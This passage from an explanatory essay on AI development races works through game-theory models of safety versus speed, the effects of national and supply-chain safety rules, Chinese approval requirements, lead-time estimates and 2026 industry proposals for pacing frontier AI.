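| Penalty on A only, but A starts ahead | Careful | Fast | $5.5 billion | $3.2 billion | 8% |

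A penalty on A alone lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points, while A's earnings collapse and B's rise sharply. In the last row, A is assumed to start far enough ahead to win 60% of the time even when it works carefully and B works fast. The same penalty then cuts the chance of disaster by more than half, and A still earns more than B. The effect of a national rule therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the country's developers are.

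The penalty also has to be large. In the earlier example, the AI Act's maximum fine for a firm with $50 billion in revenue was $1.5 billion, which would not be enough here even if the firm were certain to pay it. A year outside the European market would cost that firm $5 billion in profit, which would be enough if the firm thought the loss at least 70% likely.

### More teams and more knowledge

The firms in the example have only two choices, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team can choose any level of safety between 0 and 1. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

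Teams also differ in their "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk is:

Chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (enmity × number of teams)

The risk is zero if μ is at least as large as enmity times the number of teams. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, but its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more teams, so each team has less reason to stay safe, which is why the threshold for μ rises with the number of teams.

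When enmity and μ (how much skill matters in the race) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

Knowledge makes things worse. The formulas give these results for enmity of 1 and μ of 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
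|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

If every team's skill is public, the leading team can see how close the second team is. It can take precautions if its lead is large, but it gives up almost all of them if a rival is just behind. If teams know only their own skill, weak teams take risks with safety and strong teams do not. A team that takes such risks wins only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as teams are added. Adding teams can therefore make a race safer when skill matters a lot, but only if each team's skill is private.

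The result about knowledge raises a problem for safety laws that rely on disclosure. The reports that SB 53 requires with new models may help rivals judge how far ahead a developer is. But the reports also describe precautions, and the model doesn't include any benefit from knowing that a rival is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement. Publishing safety measures while keeping some details of capability confidential would probably preserve most of the benefit of disclosure.

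In the model, stopping a single careless team has a limited effect. With enmity and μ at 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, because the remaining four still race. A minimum safety level of 0.9 for every team would lower the risk much more, to at most 10%.

### When sanctions on unsafe developers help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when regulating a race is worthwhile. In their model, developers advance through a series of rounds, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. Safety precautions reduce a developer's earnings and hold its speed to 1. Developers who skip the precautions avoid that reduction and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

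Suppose the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way. If everyone is unsafe, everyone finishes sooner but some lose everything. The group as a whole does better with safe development when:

Risk of disaster > 1 − 1 / speed

Safe development spreads without any outside help only when:

Risk of disaster > 1 − 1 / (3 × speed)

The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe developer's winnings to a safe developer's, when each faces one safe rival and one unsafe rival. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize against the safe rival and half of it against the unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. The safe developer wins half the prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one, for a total of 0.5.

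If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone makes developers careful, so a rule changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they copy the unsafe winners, so regulation can help. Below 33%, the group gains from taking the risk, and a rule that slows everyone down does harm.

That last conclusion depends on whose losses are counted. The model includes developers' gains and losses but not the public's. Its results were similar when a disaster also hurt other participants in the race. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, the 33% threshold would fall to about 3%. For a technology that might cause mass deaths, the range in which sanctions do harm could be very small.

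The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer that is caught loses its benefit for that round. In one simulation with a 60% risk of disaster, the unsafe strategy took over even though the chance of being caught was 50% in every round. Each round was worth 4 and the final prize was worth 10,000, so losing the benefit from a few rounds hardly mattered. A small fine has the same weakness when a company hopes to dominate a huge market.

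When the prize is far off, the everyday benefits matter more than winning, and in that case safe developers did better than unsafe ones at the same 60% risk. Rules may therefore be most necessary when developers believe a decisive breakthrough is near, which is also when they have most reason to resist the rules.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added sanctions that slow unsafe developers. Other developers impose these sanctions, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and lose some speed themselves. If the sanction is strong enough to stop an unsafe rival and the prize is large enough, safe behaviour prevails throughout the range where regulation can help. But sanctions can also suppress worthwhile risk-taking. Rewards that speed up safe developers did not have this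 drawback in the scenarios where they worked.

A later summary of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), describes a way to avoid some of the harm. Developers voluntarily commit to safety, and only those that break the commitment face a sanction. This reduced unsafe behaviour where regulation was useful, without suppressing innovation elsewhere. SB 53 has a similar structure, but it requires large developers to make a commitment, although they can promise very little.

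### A weak rule on the wrong company

In the race models, each developer builds its product alone. But for many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of the two a safety rule should cover.

The general developer first brings the product to a certain level of safety, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree beforehand how to divide the revenue. Each additional step in safety costs more than the last, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one company.

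The following numbers use the paper's formulas, with equal costs and an equal split of the revenue. Safety and profit are in the model's own units.

| Minimum safety required by law | General developer's contribution | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
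| 0.50 for the general developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the general developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though it is below the existing level. The general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it has to do all the work, so the general developer contributes nothing. It saves the whole cost of its contribution, and its revenue falls only slightly. The specialist does just enough to obey the law, so the product's safety falls to 0.49.

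The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. With the same formulas, a requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, about a quarter less than with no rule. The paper proves that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety however the companies split the revenue, unless one of them takes everything. The effect is larger when the general developer has the bigger share. In the paper's own example, the companies also renegotiate the split after the 0.49 rule, and the general developer ends up with 88% of the revenue.

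A rule can't backfire in this way if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided anyway. A minimum of 0.60 applied only to the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The combination of rules in the last row doubles safety and raises both companies' profits by a third.

The companies could not achieve the same result through promises alone. The specialist moves last, so once the general developer has paid for its share of the safety work, the specialist can save money by doing less than it promised. The general developer expects this, so it does less too. A law makes both promises believable, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

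This result assumes that customers pay for safety, that one number can describe it, and that every company follows the rule. Customers do pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay little for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The result is still a useful warning that a minimum below current practice can be worse than none if it lets another company in the chain stop working on safety. The main American frontier laws and the EU rules now in force for general-purpose models regulate the first company in the chain, while the EU has postponed its rules for specialists in high-risk fields. In one of the paper's simulations, regulating the general developer alone improved safety slightly in all three specialist fields, while regulating both the developer and the specialists also raised safety in the least safe field.

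### How people behave when they fall behind

The models assume that developers either calculate their best strategy or copy others, but real people may do neither. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants took part in a simplified race. They responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

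If companies react as the experiment's participants did, a penalty that pushes a developer into second place could make that developer more reckless once the penalty ends. A one-sided rule could also make the foreign rival less reckless, because it has less reason to gamble as it catches up. But participants in an experiment don't have boards, safety staff or criminal liability, so the result is a reason to watch for the effect in companies but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

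Most race models also assume that one winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this because several advanced AI systems may coexist, and because the models leave out influences such as users' expectations. The criticism is fair for the current market, where several companies earn large revenues from similar AI systems. It is weaker if AI speeds up its own development so much that a small lead grows quickly, since the leader might then win most of the prize.

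### The objection that rivals abroad will take the lead

In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that an AI regulator would be like a DMV, the type of American office that issues driving licences and is known for its queues (Fortune, 2026). He said models would have to wait for approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints."

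This is the third row of the table in the two-firm example, where the careful firm obeys the rule and loses to the fast one, and the world is hardly any safer. The objection is strongest if the rule slows American developers substantially, Chinese developers are close enough to overtake them, and the Chinese developers are no more careful once they do.

Abiri disputes the broader claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that a lead gained by deregulation would not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, according to 2025 figures he cites. He also argues that racing without rules reduces a country's own security, because it makes tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons more widely available and rewards developers for releasing systems they can't control.

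The point about security is the stronger of the two, because a country can lose a great deal by winning a race to build something it can't control. Fast diffusion is an argument both against deregulating and against slowing down alone. If a lead disappears within months, deregulation gains a country little, but a country that slows down alone may also lose its lead within months, and its rivals will soon have the dangerous capability anyway.

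Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers the objection by estimating that concrete safety demands would reduce America's advantage in computing power, which it puts at tenfold, by perhaps 1% to 2%. A 2% loss would leave a 9.8-fold advantage. The estimate is rough, and it covers rules like those now in force rather than a long pause. Anthropic also describes a "substantial lead in compute" for democracies, though the company has an interest in the chip export controls that protect this lead.

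### China's own release rules

Sacks's forecast that China will not adopt the same constraints is only partly right. Chinese companies already face something closer to an approval process than American companies do, because the Interim Measures require an assessment and registration before many public launches. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after receiving approval.

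China's national cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (February 2024). A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process evidently does not stop most large companies from releasing products.

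Much of the testing under China's rules concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they affect what is available to Chinese users more than what Chinese laboratories can train, use internally or release abroad. The rules therefore don't show that China would slow down a dangerous model, but they do show that a country can require approval before release and still have developers close to the frontier.

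### How much delay a lead allows

Recent estimates put the best downloadable model a few months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, trailed them by about six. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

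All these figures compare public models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese laboratories may too, so the research gap could be larger or smaller than three months.

A government review that delayed a whole programme by 30 days would use up about a third of a three-month lead. But research can normally continue during a review before release, so the review would narrow the gap between products on sale without narrowing the gap in research. If every model had a 30-day review, the delays wouldn't accumulate, because each model would be released a month late and the time between releases would stay the same.

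A rule that reduces the pace of research is different, because the loss accumulates. If a rival keeps working at its old speed:

Months until the rival catches up = gap in months / share of pace lost

| Share of pace the leader loses | Three-month gap closes in | Gap of six and a half months closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 13 months |
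| 100% (a complete halt) | 3 months | 6.5 months |

These times are probably too short, because followers can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work, but have to find the next step themselves once the leader stops. Estimates from the AI Futures Project, cited by Gan, fit this explanation. They put the leading country four to eight months ahead, but its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

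On these numbers, the objection fails against the laws now in force. Documentation, testing and incident reports are unlikely to slow a large laboratory by even a tenth, and a slowdown of that size would take years to erase the lead. The objection is much stronger against a long halt in one country, because a country that stopped for a year would probably lose most or all of its lead.

The gap also limits how long a national rule can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. If the United States blocked every American model with a certain hacking skill, a downloadable model might offer the same skill about six months later. The delay could give software companies time to find and fix many of the weaknesses such a model would exploit, but it would not stop the capability from spreading.

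A leading firm may not need to respond to every advance its rival makes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets too far ahead of it. In one pattern of behaviour, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and then pauses. The leader resumes when either safety knowledge or the follower catches up.

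The leader's pause is useful even though the follower keeps going, because the danger depends on the most capable model in existence. The follower adds nothing to that danger until it catches up. Once the firms are level, both have to pause to reduce the danger. In the same pattern, they do so only if they are not already too far beyond what is safe; otherwise, both race. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep if the firms make it early.

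### Proposals for shared limits

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known plan to slow all the leading developers together. More than a thousand employees of AI laboratories had asked for something similar in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two would be valuable because current models are finally capable enough to teach researchers how dangerous behaviour arises. The plan has three steps:

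- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate the talks or grant a narrow antitrust exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI,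 xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours.

Constantin pointed out that EU law already requires much of what Amodei proposed, including adversarial testing and incident reports. The new parts of his plan are limits on the pace of development and evaluators placed permanently inside companies, neither of which is in the AI Act.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies and burden new ones with costs they can't afford. It also questions the independence of evaluators with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. It says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

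An agreement that makes the race safer could also work as a cartel, because it protects the companies already in front. In the two-firm example, both firms earned more when neither could go fast, so profit alone is not evidence of whether an agreement improves safety. An agreement would be easier to trust if a government set the limit, someone other than the developer paid the evaluators, and the limit applied only to models above a certain capability, so that smaller companies could catch up.

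Governments were less enthusiastic about a slowdown than the companies were. Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The same article quotes China's state-run Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The signatories of the White House accord of 29 September agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This gives competitors an official reason to talk, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

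In November Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the overall pace, and set a specific speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still trying to stay in front while it calls for restraint. He argues that this encourages others to race as well, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

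On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Laboratories would agree on the ceilings and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. These limits would restrict capability directly, so a company couldn't satisfy them merely by publishing a document.

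Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and doesn't depend on a particular set of exam questions.

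Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

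This objection is serious, because a limit based on a poor measure would hold back developers that respected its purpose and favour those that found a way around it. The companies could probably combine several measures, including tests of hacking and AI research ability, and let the embedded evaluators choose some of the tests in secret. They would still have to decide how much capability is too much. No Chinese developer has agreed to any of the limits.
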